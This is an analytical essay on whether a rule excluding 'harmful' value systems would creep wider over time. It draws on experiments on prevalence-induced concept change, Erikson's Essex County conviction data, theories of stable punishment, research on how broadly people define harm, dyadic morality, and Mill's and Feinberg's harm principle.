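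Only a few experiments have tested anything like a concept of harm. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) tested one of the six concepts in Haslam's original paper. The researchers asked 138 students whether each of 240 short descriptions was part of a mental illness. Some described clear symptoms, such as being unable to tell what is real, and others described harmless habits, such as smacking one's lips while eating. When clear symptoms became rare, students became somewhat more likely to judge descriptions as part of an illness, particularly ambiguous ones such as having few social contacts. The effect was small (*p* = 0.02), and the researchers calculated that a study of this size had only about a 65% chance of detecting it. They call for larger replications.

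The effect is disputed for judgments of body size. In 2022, Sean Devine and colleagues showed 419 young women 800 computer-generated images of women's bodies. As the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%, the women became more likely to judge average bodies overweight. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats recent psychology experiments, repeated this one with 201 women in 2024 and found no significant effect. Its estimate was in the same direction but much smaller (0.53, against 3.85 in the original).

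The project blamed the design, because the original researchers had counted every body with a body mass index above about 20 as "overweight" when they chose which images to make rare. People disagreed about bodies with an index between about 23 and 32, so the experiment showed few of the images most likely to reveal a shift. In their reply, published by Transparent Replications, Devine and colleagues pooled the data from all 620 women and found a clear effect. But about two-thirds of those women came from the original study, so the pooled result is not independent confirmation. The original experiment also found no support for its two hypotheses about how women would judge their own bodies.

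There is less evidence on men. Albrecht and Spektor describe the effect as absent when men judge body size. That is too sweeping, because the 2024 study they cite reported that young men's judgements shifted when muscular bodies became more common, though not when thin ones did. If the effect depends on which bodies people have learned to care about, a general rule about range and rank can't fully explain it.

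Some people also resist the effect better than others. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) found in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* that older adults shifted less than younger ones in both colour and ethical judgements. In their model, a tendency to repeat earlier answers explained part of the difference. Ammalainen and Eppinger (2026) found in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, an experiment with 81 people, that those who were more confident before the target became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. A panel of older, confident people might therefore keep a category steadier than a panel of students would, but this would not necessarily make its judgements wiser.

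### From an hour to several decades

The concepts Haslam studied changed over decades, as researchers revised definitions, argued about them and trained successors. The students in these experiments worked alone and from memory, with no precedents to consult. Written precedents might keep a standard steady for much longer than memory does. But a person who grew up after clear cases had become rare would have no stricter standard to remember. Albrecht and Spektor say it is still unclear whether the effect changes a category permanently or fades once people forget the recent run of items. Speerforck and colleagues also do not know what years of exposure would do.

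The effect also depends on how much harm people see, which may differ from how much there is. If violence fell by half but news coverage of it doubled, people would encounter more clear cases than before and, judging by the experiments, their concept of violence should narrow. Prejudice fits the theory better than most of Haslam's examples, because fewer Americans were endorsing its open forms. Psychologists were studying bullying more than ever in the 1990s, so there is no comparable reason to think that clear cases of it were disappearing from their view.

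These tasks can't explain every kind of creep, either. The dots, faces and proposals each varied along a single scale, from clear members of the category to clear non-members. A shift along such a scale resembles vertical creep, the spread to milder cases, but not horizontal creep, which extended the term "bullying" to conduct in offices. The evidence from large collections of text is mainly about horizontal creep, and its findings on milder cases are mixed. The experiments therefore offer a plausible mechanism for vertical creep, which is harder to find in the historical record.

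The effect of this widening on an exclusion rule depends largely on whether it repeats. Suppose a panel excludes torturers until almost none are left, then begins to exclude communities that smack their children. Once those are rare too, the same mechanism could make the next mildest practice look harsh, much as the sociologist Émile Durkheim imagined that a society of saints would treat trivial faults as crimes. None of these experiments tested whether the widening repeats, because participants' decisions had no effect on what they saw next, so the supply of borderline cases never ran out.

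### Judging without an answer key

Lyu and colleagues point out that anyone with the information needed to give perfect feedback would not need people to do the task. Radiologists may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour. A panel that decides which value systems are harmful has a worse problem, because no later test can show whether a way of life was harmful enough to exclude. Besides lacking feedback, the panel would not know how common harmful value systems are and would have no clear standard for borderline cases. People have widened categories most reliably under these three conditions.

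Any feedback the panel got would probably be lopsided. Everyone would hear about it if the panel tolerated a group that went on to torture people, but a harmless group that it excluded would never get the chance to prove itself harmless. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which false feedback led people to believe they were missing more targets than they were. These participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result in a breast-screening task, where exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. A panel that heard only about groups it should have excluded might therefore widen the category faster than one that got no feedback.

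Lyu and colleagues discuss one remedy for medical screening, which is to mix cases with known answers into the normal workload and tell people immediately how they did. The drafters of an exclusion rule could similarly decide a few hundred imaginary cases in advance, including many that they disliked but meant to tolerate, and regularly mix these into the panel's real cases. The feedback would have to come quickly, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from summaries given after a block of answers, although all the evidence on that came from a single publication. The feedback would show the panel how far it had moved from the drafters' judgement, but not whether that judgement was right.

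## Does a society always find about the same amount of conduct to condemn?

The amount of conduct that societies punish has varied too much for them to have a fixed quota, although the idea that they do has a long history in sociology. If they did, people would find other values to condemn each time an exclusion rule removed the worst ones, and there would always be more to exclude.

### The society of saints

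The idea goes back to Durkheim's *The Rules of Sociological Method*, published in French in 1895. Durkheim (1982, English translation) imagines a monastery of perfect people. They commit no ordinary crimes, but trivial faults cause the same scandal there as crimes do elsewhere, and if the monks have the power to punish, they treat those faults as crimes.

Durkheim's explanation is based on the strength of shared feelings. Theft and dishonest dealing both offend people's respect for property, but dishonest dealing offends it less, so society punishes thieves and merely disapproves of dishonest businessmen. Theft would disappear only if that respect grew much stronger throughout society. People would then also react more strongly to dishonest contracts, and some of these would become crimes. Durkheim thought something similar had already happened with violence, as growing respect for individual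 dignity made assaults rarer and led the law to punish insults and slander.

Durkheim's account differs somewhat from prevalence-induced concept change, in which rarity itself leads people to count milder cases. He thought that the absence of a crime would strengthen feeling against it, but in his account stronger feeling comes first, and makes crime rarer and people stricter at the same time. So how a society gets rid of its worst values may matter. If everyone came to abhor torture, they would probably become stricter about lesser cruelties too, whereas sending the torturers away would not require anyone who stayed to change their mind.

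Durkheim also thought that crime was useful. *Wayward Puritans*, by the sociologist Kai Erikson (1966), quotes an earlier book by Durkheim that describes how people in a small town react to a scandal. They stop each other in the street, visit each other and share their indignation, and this draws them together. He thought crime had a second use, because a society strict enough to prevent all of it would also crush reformers. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and medieval heretics prepared the way for freedom of thought.

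None of this means that societies adjust what they condemn to keep the amount constant, and Durkheim did not quite say so. He believed each type of society had a normal level of crime, but he also reported that crime in France had risen by about 300% since the start of the century, and he suspected that most of the increase was unhealthy.

### Quakers in Essex County

Erikson proposed the stronger idea that a community punishes a roughly constant number of offenders. It has limited numbers of constables, courts and cells, and he suggested that it adjusts its definition of bad behaviour to keep them in use. To test this against real records, he counted convictions in the court of Essex County, Massachusetts, from 1651 to 1680. Puritan neighbours watched each other closely and reported almost everything, so he thought the records were nearly complete. The rates below are for five-year periods.

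| Period | Convictions per 100 people | Offenders per 100 people | Offenders per 100, without Quakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1651–55 | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.56 |
| 1656–60 | 5.29 | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| 1661–65 | 6.46 | 3.64 | 2.89 |
| 1666–70 | 5.38 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 1671–75 | 4.38 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 1676–80 | 4.15 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

The temporary rise in convictions came from 51 Quakers, who were convicted 383 times, mostly for staying away from church. Yet the number of offenders hardly changed, as if the Quakers had taken other people's places. Erikson doubted that these Quakers would have broken the law anyway, because they had almost no convictions before or after the conflict. Perhaps the court was too alarmed by Quakers to bother with other offenders, or perhaps other potential offenders held back during the conflict.

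The offender rate is strikingly steady, but Erikson turned to it only after noting that the conviction rate hardly supported his idea. Convictions also more closely measure how much conduct a community condemns, and they rose by half within ten years.

The offender rate also depends on population figures that Erikson pieced together from old estimates and tax levies. If his figure for 1661–65 is 10% too high or too low, the true rate could be from 3.3 to 4.0, a range about five times as wide as the variation in the table. For the last period, he had to guess how far a war with Native Americans had reduced the population. If it had stayed at 8,900 instead of falling to 7,500, the rate would have been 3.0. Counting offenders also took some guesswork, since clerks spelled one regular defendant's name in at least fourteen ways. Erikson admitted that his evidence was thin for such a weighty theory.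 In neighbouring Plymouth Colony, the records from 1633 to 1679 mostly show change.

### Is punishment constant?

Blumstein and Cohen (1973), in *A Theory of the Stability of Punishment*, argued that the total amount of punishment stays constant, whatever happens to crime. They wrote the total as

*a* = ∫ *g*(*x*) *C*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* above *B*₀

Here *x* is how serious an act is, *f*(*x*) is how common such acts are, *C*(*x*) is the chance of arrest and conviction, and *g*(*x*) is the severity of the punishment. *B*₀ is the threshold above which society treats an act as a crime. If people behave better, *a* falls, and society restores it by lowering *B*₀ or punishing more harshly.

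Suppose that in a year 100 people commit robbery and 200 commit theft, that courts convict half of each, and that robbers get two years in prison and thieves get one. The total is

100 × 0.5 × 2 + 200 × 0.5 × 1 = 200 years.

If robberies fall to 50, the total drops to 150 years. Society could make up the missing 50 years by convicting half of the 400 vandals it used to ignore and locking each up for three months. It could also double the sentence for robbery, without making any new kind of conduct a crime. So even if total punishment were constant, the category of crime would not have to widen.

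For a time, imprisonment rates seemed to support the idea that a society always finds about the same amount of conduct to condemn. Between 1930 and 1970 the United States held an average of 110.2 prisoners per 100,000 people, with a standard deviation of only 8.9, while its population grew by more than half. In Norway the average was 52.5 from 1880 to 1964, with a standard deviation of 8.2.

Blumstein and Cohen also saw signs that Americans had become more lenient about minor offences as serious crime rose in the 1960s. Over the decade, total arrests rose by 31%, but arrests for gambling fell by 38% and arrests for vagrancy by about 42%. Drug arrests increased more than eightfold, which looks like a serious exception. They attributed this to a delay, and pointed out that Congress reduced possession of marijuana for personal use from a felony to a misdemeanour in 1970. They may have been right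 about marijuana, but a theory is very hard to refute if it allows delays of any length.

Other researchers soon disagreed. *Crime and Punishment Reconsidered* (1981) analysed several series of imprisonment and prison admission rates and found no support for the theory. The later rise in US imprisonment was stronger evidence against it. By the late 2000s the rate had reached about 500 per 100,000, roughly five times its 1970 level. Blumstein and Cohen had claimed stability only for relatively stable periods, but the theory has very little content if a fivefold rise shows only that a period was unstable.

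### Defining deviancy down, and up

In *Defining Deviancy Down*, the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1993) complained that Americans were condemning too little, even though American prisons were filling quickly. He accepted Erikson's suggestion that a community can recognise only a limited amount of deviance. He argued that bad behaviour had risen beyond that limit, so Americans had begun to treat much of it as normal.

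Moynihan is more convincing on family life than on mental hospitals. The number of adults in New York's state mental hospitals fell from 93,314 in 1955 to 11,363 in 1992, partly because doctors had new tranquillisers and partly because reformers expected community clinics to take over. But the state could stop confining people without deciding that they were well. On family life, he cites the large rise in births outside marriage over thirty years and quotes a summary of American textbooks in which divorce is no longer "deviant or tragic".

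On violent crime, Moynihan contrasts the St Valentine's Day Massacre of 1929, when gangsters killed seven rivals in Chicago and shocked the country, with drug murders in 1992 that newspapers reported on their inside pages. People may well have become harder to shock, but they had not become lenient. Moynihan himself mentions that the country was building prisons "at a prodigious rate" and that politicians were competing to find new uses for the death penalty.

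The columnist Charles Krauthammer replied in the New Republic with *Defining Deviancy Up* (1993). He agreed that Americans were excusing conduct they had once condemned, but argued that they were also condemning conduct they had once thought normal. His examples included broader ideas of child abuse and date rape, which he thought made ordinary middle-class life look sinister. Haslam later included abuse among the six concepts in his account of concept creep.

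The two essays are compatible, since people can relax some standards while they tighten others. But both writers chose examples to suit their arguments, and neither tried to add up all the conduct a society condemns. Moynihan wrote that his "Durkheim constant" adjusts both upwards and downwards, which makes it difficult to say what evidence could count against it.

### Acts that people stopped condemning

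Categories of condemned conduct can shrink, sometimes within a couple of decades. The Essex court fined one woman ten shillings for wearing a silk hood, and ordered a man who lived alone to move in with a respectable family within six weeks or be sent to the house of correction. It convicted Quakers of 171 offences against the church between 1661 and 1665, but of only two between 1676 and 1680. England and Wales decriminalised attempted suicide in 1961, and sex in private between consenting men over 21 in 1967.

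But most of these were offences against God, rank or decency, so they are weak evidence that concepts of harm shrink. Witchcraft is a better example, because the Puritans objected to witches partly for the harm they believed witches did, such as tormenting children and killing cattle. People later stopped prosecuting witches because they no longer believed that anyone could do these things by witchcraft, which didn't require them to become more tolerant of torment. Similarly, if drafters excluded a value system because they were mistaken about its effects, later generations could correct the mistake and readmit the value system, unless lock-in had made the exclusion permanent.

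Its followers might remain under suspicion even then. Erikson observes that a community marks someone as a criminal in a dramatic public trial but releases the person from prison with little public notice, so the neighbours never quite learn that the matter is over.

### After the worst values are gone

People debating this question often treat three claims as one: that the amount of condemnation stays constant, that the threshold for condemnation moves as clear cases become rare, and that condemnation moves to new targets. These claims have different implications for a society that has already excluded its worst values.

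If a society always found about the same amount of conduct to condemn, it would have to replace each group it excluded with another, indefinitely. The Essex convictions and American imprisonment rates are both strong reasons to doubt that the amount is constant.

A moving threshold is much less alarming, because the total can still fall. In the earlier example with dots, the student whose boundary shifted would end up calling about 34% of them blue, far more than the 6% that came from the bluer half of the range but well below the 50% at the start. Laboratory experiments support this kind of shift, at least when people judge without feedback. Such a shift would extend an exclusion rule from torture towards milder cruelty, such as smacking children, but not towards unpopular theology.

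If a society finds new people to condemn, they need not resemble those it condemned before. Erikson describes three waves of persecution in Massachusetts, against religious dissenters in the 1630s, Quakers from the late 1650s and supposed witches in 1692. In his view, the colonists worked out what kind of community they were by deciding whom to cast out. By the time of the witch trials, their old enemies had retreated and they no longer felt sure of their special place in God's plan, so they looked for the Devil among their neighbours.

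Drafters should worry about this pattern most, because it can lead a society to condemn people who harm nobody. The evidence is a few episodes that Erikson interpreted long afterwards, which is enough to show that the pattern can occur but not how often it does. It also doesn't depend on clear cases of harm becoming rare, since an anxious society could start condemning a harmless sect while it still had plenty of torturers.

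The people who enforce a rule may also want to keep busy. Blumstein and Cohen predicted that if crime fell, the police and prison agencies that had grown on federal money would look for something else to do. Spare capacity does not always have this effect. American prisons had plenty of room in the 1960s, but the number of prisoners fell anyway. A permanent panel would still have some reason to look for new cases, and drafters could remove that reason by disbanding the panel once the clear cases ran out.

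## Who has broad concepts of harm, and do people see harm in whatever they condemn?

How far a harm-based rule reaches depends partly on who applies it, because some people count more things as harm than others do. These differences are mostly modest but can be very large in politically charged cases. A more serious worry is that people who condemn a way of life may come to believe sincerely that it hurts someone. Psychologists have good evidence that this happens, though they disagree about whether it always does.

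### One person's concepts of harm

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) uses 40 very short stories to measure how inclusive a person's concepts of harm are. Ten stories each are about bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, fifteen-year-old Danny moves to another state for his father's new job and finds it hard to make friends. In another, Dolly sees two African American men walking towards her in a shopping mall and clutches her purse without realising it. Participants rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that Danny's story is an example of trauma, or Dolly's of prejudice. The average of all 40 ratings is the person's harm concept breadth.

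The researchers gave the questionnaire to two groups of American online workers (350 and 301 people) and to 339 psychology students in Australia. All three groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.3, which indicates slight agreement. The scale was reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.87 to 0.90 out of 1. People who had a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of prejudice and trauma, and the link with mental disorder was weaker.

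Among the second group of American workers, breadth of harm concepts correlated most strongly with the weight people gave to harm in moral judgement (0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with political liberalism (0.40). By those figures, someone one standard deviation more liberal than average would score only about 0.24 points higher on the six-point scale. Among the Australian students, the correlation with liberalism was 0.16. Women scored higher than men in both groups, by 0.18 and 0.27 points.

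Students who felt more sympathy for people in distress had somewhat broader concepts of harm (0.21), but those more inclined to take another person's point of view did not (0.01). Open-mindedness made no significant difference. Among the workers, age, education and a tendency to feel unjustly treated also made no significant difference. These results count against the popular view that broad concepts are a symptom of fragility in young graduates, although students prone to anxiety and low mood did have slightly broader concepts (0.20). McGrath and Haslam acknowledge that 65-year-olds who do piecework online may not be typical of older people.

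They also checked whether high scorers define all categories broadly, by asking questions such as whether chess is a sport and whether yeast is an animal. Breadth on these questions correlated weakly with harm concept breadth, positively among the workers (0.22) and negatively among the students (−0.12), so a general tendency to define words broadly explains little of why people's concepts of harm differ in breadth.

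Tse and Haslam (2023), in *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, measured two kinds of conceptual breadth separately. For vertical breadth, they described each of several disorders at five levels, from severe to very mild, and counted how many of the descriptions a person called a disorder. For horizontal breadth, they used 15 different problems, including some that the American diagnostic manual leaves out, such as jealousy and selfishness. The two kinds of breadth correlated at about 0.5 in two representative American samples of 298 people each. So a panel member who readily includes milder cases will probably also include new kinds of cases readily.

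The links with politics were weak. More liberal people included slightly more kinds of problem (0.17 and 0.14) but did not set a significantly lower threshold of severity. Men and women did not differ. The paper's abstract describes younger people as having broader concepts, but this was clear in only one of the two samples.

A broad concept can make people kinder or harsher, depending on what it covers. Tse and Haslam found that people with broad concepts of mental disorder were slightly more willing to have someone with a disorder as a neighbour. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study in which people with broad concepts of sexism and sexual harassment thought that men responsible for workplace sexism deserved more punishment. "Harmful" in an exclusion rule is much closer to "sexist" than to "depressed". Because the rule sets the penalty in advance, a group that barely met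 the definition would lose as much as a group of torturers.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Australia. According to the same review, Asian Americans tended to have narrower concepts of mental disorder than White Americans, which partly explained their less favourable attitudes to seeking help. If such differences exist within one country, American online workers are a poor guide to how people elsewhere would interpret a rule meant for all of humanity.

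### Does widening belong to the left?

In a 2016 commentary (its opening appears in Man Without Qualities' *Why Concepts Creep to the Left*, 2016), Haidt argues that concept creep has happened mainly to concepts that serve a left-liberal agenda. In his account, universities, and psychology departments in particular, lost most of their conservatives just as partisans were becoming more hostile to each other. Scholars then had a motive to stretch concepts such as trauma and prejudice, and few of their colleagues had a motive to object. He borrows the phrase "intuitive prosecutors" for people who use the stretched concepts against their enemies in the culture war.

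The correlations with liberalism give this some support. But Haslam chose his six concepts from psychology, and most concern protecting vulnerable people, which liberals tend to emphasise. Harper, Purser and Baguley (2023), in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, added three that they expected to matter more to conservatives: terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility. They asked 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021 to rate how well 120 examples represented their categories, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The table gives some of the American medians.

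| Category | Kind of example | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Racism | 90.6 | 64.8 |
| Prejudice | Homophobia | 74.0 | 32.4 |
| Trauma | Being a victim oneself | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| Trauma | Common bad experiences | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Terrorism | Political violence | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Terrorism | Activism | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Sexual deviance | Interest in illegal acts | 91.0 | 89.0 |
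| Sexual deviance | Non-heterosexual acts | 0.0 | 58.6 |

Liberals and conservatives each had broader concepts in the areas they cared about, and the pattern was stronger in the American sample than in the British one. There were exceptions; in Britain, for example, conservatives were more willing than liberals to count common misfortunes, such as a smashed phone, as trauma.

Liberals and conservatives gave nearly identical ratings to shooting a politician, attraction to children and similar examples. Their ratings differed for protesters who occupy a museum for a day and for sex between two men. A politically mixed panel might therefore apply a rule against torture quite consistently to torturers, but split along party lines if someone proposed extending it.

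Like the Harm Concept Breadth Scale, the study compares people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's concepts grew. Left-wing writers are also among the main critics of the expansion of psychiatric diagnosis, which many of them blame on drug companies. Haidt's explanation may still be right about universities. It would apply equally well to a conservative institution that had lost its liberals, and it is a good reason not to let one faction supply the whole panel.

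A person can apply one of Harper and colleagues' conservative categories, such as deviance, to an act without thinking that the act harms anyone. A rule that excludes only harmful values would then protect the people who do it. How well it protects them depends on whether people can judge an act deviant without also judging it harmful.

### How condemned acts come to look harmful

The psychologist Kurt Gray believes that people mostly can't condemn an act without seeing harm in it. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people understand every moral wrong through a template with two roles, an agent who acts intentionally and a victim who suffers. They call this pair a dyad, and the theory is known as dyadic morality. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) sets out a fuller version, in which people condemn an act when it breaks a norm, provokes a bad feeling and is perceived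 by them as harming someone. Gray repeated the claim in a 2025 book, *Outraged*, and told Deseret News (2025) that people condemn things "based on how harmful they feel to us".

People condemn what they think is harmful, but Gray and his colleagues think people also infer harm from wrongness, which makes the theory troubling for a harm test. If every wrong needs a victim, someone already sure that an act is wrong will tend to perceive a victim even when there doesn't seem to be one.

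Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014 in five experiments on "harmless wrongs", such as odd but private sexual practices. In one, people were more likely to see a victim in these acts when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they saw the victim at once and didn't invent one later as an excuse. *Moralization and Harmification* (Schein and Gray, 2016) describes others that measured the effect indirectly, in which people who had just considered bizarre sexual practices rated injuries as more painful and saw more suffering in children's faces.

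The indirect results are less convincing than the first. Reading about something revolting may put people in a worse mood, so that they see everything more negatively, including faces, without believing that the act hurt a child. The experiments suggest that condemnation makes suffering easier to see, but they don't show that someone ruling on a particular group, with time to think and evidence to read, would invent a victim.

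Schein and Gray combine the two inferences into a loop, in which seeing something as harmful makes it seem wrong, and seeing it as wrong makes it seem more harmful. They imagine a sheltered person who sees a pornographic magazine for the first time. A faint sense that it might hurt someone makes it seem slightly immoral, which leads the person to look for more harm, until the person believes that pornography turns men into sexual predators who may molest their own daughters. They think the same loop drives concept creep, and call it "relentless".

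Whether a loop like this runs away depends on how strong its two links are. Suppose a person's distaste for an act makes it seem wrong by *d* points, each point of wrongness adds *a* points of perceived harm, and each point of harm adds *b* points of wrongness. As long as *ab* is less than 1, perceived harm settles at

*ad* / (1 − *ab*).

If *d* is 1 and both links are 0.5, perceived harm first rises to 0.5. This raises wrongness to 1.25, which in turn raises harm to 0.625. The process levels off at 0.67 for harm and 1.33 for wrongness. It continues to the top of the scale only if *ab* is 1 or more. Schein and Gray do not estimate either link in their short commentary, which is built on examples, so calling the process "relentless" goes beyond their evidence. But even when the process levels off, people end up seeing some harm in an act they first saw as harmless.

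Many historical cases fit this pattern. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) quotes a claim from a nineteenth-century health guide that masturbation was more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox. The paper presents this as a case of perceived harm leading to condemnation. But Christian moralists had condemned masturbation long before doctors claimed that it ruined people's health, so the belief that it was harmful may equally well have come from the condemnation.

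### Can people condemn an act that they think is harmless?

Haidt's best-known experiments seem to show that people can condemn an act without seeing harm in it. Around 2000, he and two colleagues interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia about several stories, including one in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only about a fifth of the students found this acceptable. Many of the others mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both. They tended to drop the argument but still judge the act wrong, and some said they just knew it was. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

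On this view, people condemn some acts directly, out of disgust, loyalty or respect for authority, and mention harm because it sounds like a proper reason. This view is part of the background to moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop. The theory treats harm as one of at least five separate moral concerns, alongside fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Gray's side replies that the students never really believed the story. The psychologist Edward Royzman and two colleagues argued similarly in 2015 that most readers are not convinced the siblings' act was harmless, and so have good reason to object. Even if an experimenter says that nobody was hurt, readers know that incest often causes harm.

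Other researchers have asked people to rate acts for both harm and impurity and compared how well each rating predicts condemnation. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* (2017), both ratings predicted it. Harm mattered about equally whether people acted on themselves or on someone else, while impurity mattered more for acts that people did to themselves. This is evidence against the view that harm explains all condemnation, since impurity ratings helped predict it even when harm ratings were taken into account. It is also evidence against the idea that people set harm aside when they judge private conduct.

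Some critics think the dyadic account is too simple. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admire its simplicity but doubt that one template can cover all the findings on moral judgement. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (2021) objects that Gray's group define moral wrongs by a fixed set of conditions, whereas decades of research suggest that people's categories shift with context.

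The most important objection is that Gray's group stretches the word "harm". Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), defenders of moral foundations theory accuse the group of a bait-and-switch. They say it makes the seemingly bold claim that all morality is about harm, then defends it by counting damage to groups, institutions and even the spirit as harm. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022) does something like this openly, treating violations of purity as "higher-order harms" that make sense only within a worldview. For example, a child can see at once why biting a sister is wrong, but has to learn a religious outlook to see why eating pork is wrong.

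If "harm" covers all of that, Gray is probably right that people see harm in nearly everything they condemn, and a harm test will exclude nearly everything they condemn. He is probably wrong about some cases if "harm" covers only injury that someone outside the worldview could recognise, and a test based on that narrower definition could work. The psychologists disagree about how to define harm, and drafters would have to write a definition down.

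### A harm test in the hands of people who disapprove

Gray's account is the more pessimistic one for drafters, because it implies that people sincerely believe the things they condemn are harmful, so there is no dishonesty to catch. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* recounts that after Schein and Gray made their case in the New York Times, a Southern Baptist preacher emailed to thank them for finally recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. A panel member like him, instructed to consider only harm, could follow that instruction faithfully and still vote to exclude gay couples.

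Haidt's account leaves more room for restraint, since it implies that a panel member could say "this disgusts me, but I can't name anyone it hurts" and vote to tolerate it. But the students in his study began by claiming harms, and dropped those claims only because an interviewer who knew the facts of the story challenged each one. Real cases have no author who can rule out hidden harm, so the panel would need someone to challenge claims of harm and a rule that doubtful claims fail.

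There is reasonable experimental support for the claim that condemning something makes it look more harmful. That effect is enough to make a panel stretch a narrow rule some way towards views it disapproves of. The stronger claim, that people never condemn without perceiving harm, is unproven and depends heavily on how harm is defined, but drafters don't need to settle it to see the risk.

Disapproval is not the same as dislike, however. Schein and Gray say that the loop never starts without an initial inkling of harm, and the matter stays one of taste. A panel might find Carlsmith's imaginary sect, who fill their backyards with boxes of paperclips, merely silly, and would not exclude them for that alone. Exclusion would become more likely if a panel member began to wonder what it was like for children to grow up there. Heretics, sexual minorities and political radicals face a much greater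 risk of exclusion from the start, because many people already think that they do wrong.

The process can also reverse. Schein and Gray point out that campaigners for gay marriage won people over largely by drawing attention to a rival harm, the suffering of gay couples and their families. In its 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage, the US Supreme Court declared that the existing laws "harm and humiliate the children of same-sex couples". Tobacco companies tried the same approach, presenting smoking bans as an attack on self-determination, but it failed once people learned that the companies had hidden evidence that smoking causes cancer. People can also abandon the worldview that made an act seem harmful, as many Europeans did when they stopped believing that masturbation endangered the soul.

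Both of these take time, and the first requires that the condemned group can still argue its case. Gay couples had votes, lawyers and sympathetic relatives when they campaigned. A group that had lost its share of the future under an exclusion rule might have none of these. If lock-in had also fixed the prevailing worldview, waiting for people to stop believing in the harm would not help either.

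## Can harm be kept apart from offence once psychological injury counts?

Drafters can treat psychological injury as harm and still keep harm apart from offence, but not by measuring how much people suffer. Someone who hates a way of life may suffer badly just from knowing it exists. If that distress counted as harm, people could get any value system excluded by hating it enough.

### Mill's principle and Feinberg's repairs

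In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and not because others find their conduct immoral. Harcourt (1999) points out in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that the principle grew more complicated as Mill's essay went on. By the end, Mill was concerned with injuries to certain interests that people ought to treat as rights. He needed a limit like this because almost anything a person does can badly affect someone else. Holtug (2002) observes in *The harm principle* that the principle does little to protect liberty if every negative effect counts as harm.

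Mill knew that many people regard conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves. He replied that a person's feeling for their own opinion is no more comparable to someone else's offence at it than an owner's wish to keep a purse is to a thief's wish to take it. But the analogy holds only if people own their way of life as they own a purse, which is roughly what his opponents denied.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a stricter definition, under which an act harms someone only if it sets back their interests and also wrongs them, meaning that it violates their rights without justification or excuse. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is not harmed in this sense, because the competitor has not violated the baker's rights. A trespasser who crosses a field without damaging it wrongs the owner but does not harm them, because the owner's interests are not set back.

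Feinberg (1988), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, treats offence as a separate ground for legal prohibition. It covers states such as shock and disgust, and it justifies less. Lawmakers first have to judge how serious the offence is:

- how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people would feel it
- how easily people could avoid it
- whether they chose to expose themselves to it
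- whether only unusually sensitive people would mind

They then weigh this against how valuable the conduct is to the person and to society, whether the person could do it elsewhere, and whether the motive is spite. A couple who have sex on a crowded bus fail this test because the other passengers can't easily get away and the couple could go home, while an obscene novel passes because a reader can close it.

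These tests suit things that people see, hear or smell. Feinberg recognised that some offences go deeper than a nuisance, and that people can feel them without witnessing the act, as when they learn that someone has secretly mistreated a corpse. He concluded that a person outraged merely by knowing about an act has no personal grievance. They are upset because they think the act is wrong, so a law to spare them the upset would enforce their morality.

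### When everyone argues from harm

In 1957 an official committee recommended that England stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. Two years later the judge Patrick Devlin disagreed in a lecture that openly defended the enforcement of morality. He argued that lawmakers could not ignore deeply felt disgust, and that people might calmly consider a vice "so abominable that its mere presence is an offence".

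Devlin also argued that a society without a shared morality would disintegrate, which is a claim about harm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had produced no evidence for it and that it deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Most legal philosophers came to think Hart had won, and the harm principle became the standard way to separate law from morality.

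Harcourt argues that the principle's success then undermined it. People who wanted to ban prostitution, pornography or public drinking stopped calling these things immoral and started calling them harmful.

His account of loitering shows how this happened. In the 1960s American cities mostly banned loitering as a nuisance. Cincinnati made it a crime for a group to behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by", and Jacksonville's ordinance covered "habitual loafers". The US Supreme Court struck down both laws in the early 1970s. Jacksonville's law seemed to rest on the assumption that arresting idlers prevented crime, an idea that Justice William Douglas thought too extravagant to discuss at length. Courts generally required a loitering law to distinguish people who were just standing around from people who were, for example, selling drugs.

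*Broken Windows*, a 1982 essay by James Q. Wilson and George Kelling, argued that minor disorder leads to serious crime because it suggests that nobody is in control of a neighbourhood. On this theory, a beggar who merely annoyed passers-by was helping to cause robberies. New York City called Kelling as an expert witness to defend its restrictions on begging. Chicago banned people from loitering with suspected gang members, and supporters of the ban told the Supreme Court that violence had fallen sharply where the police enforced it.

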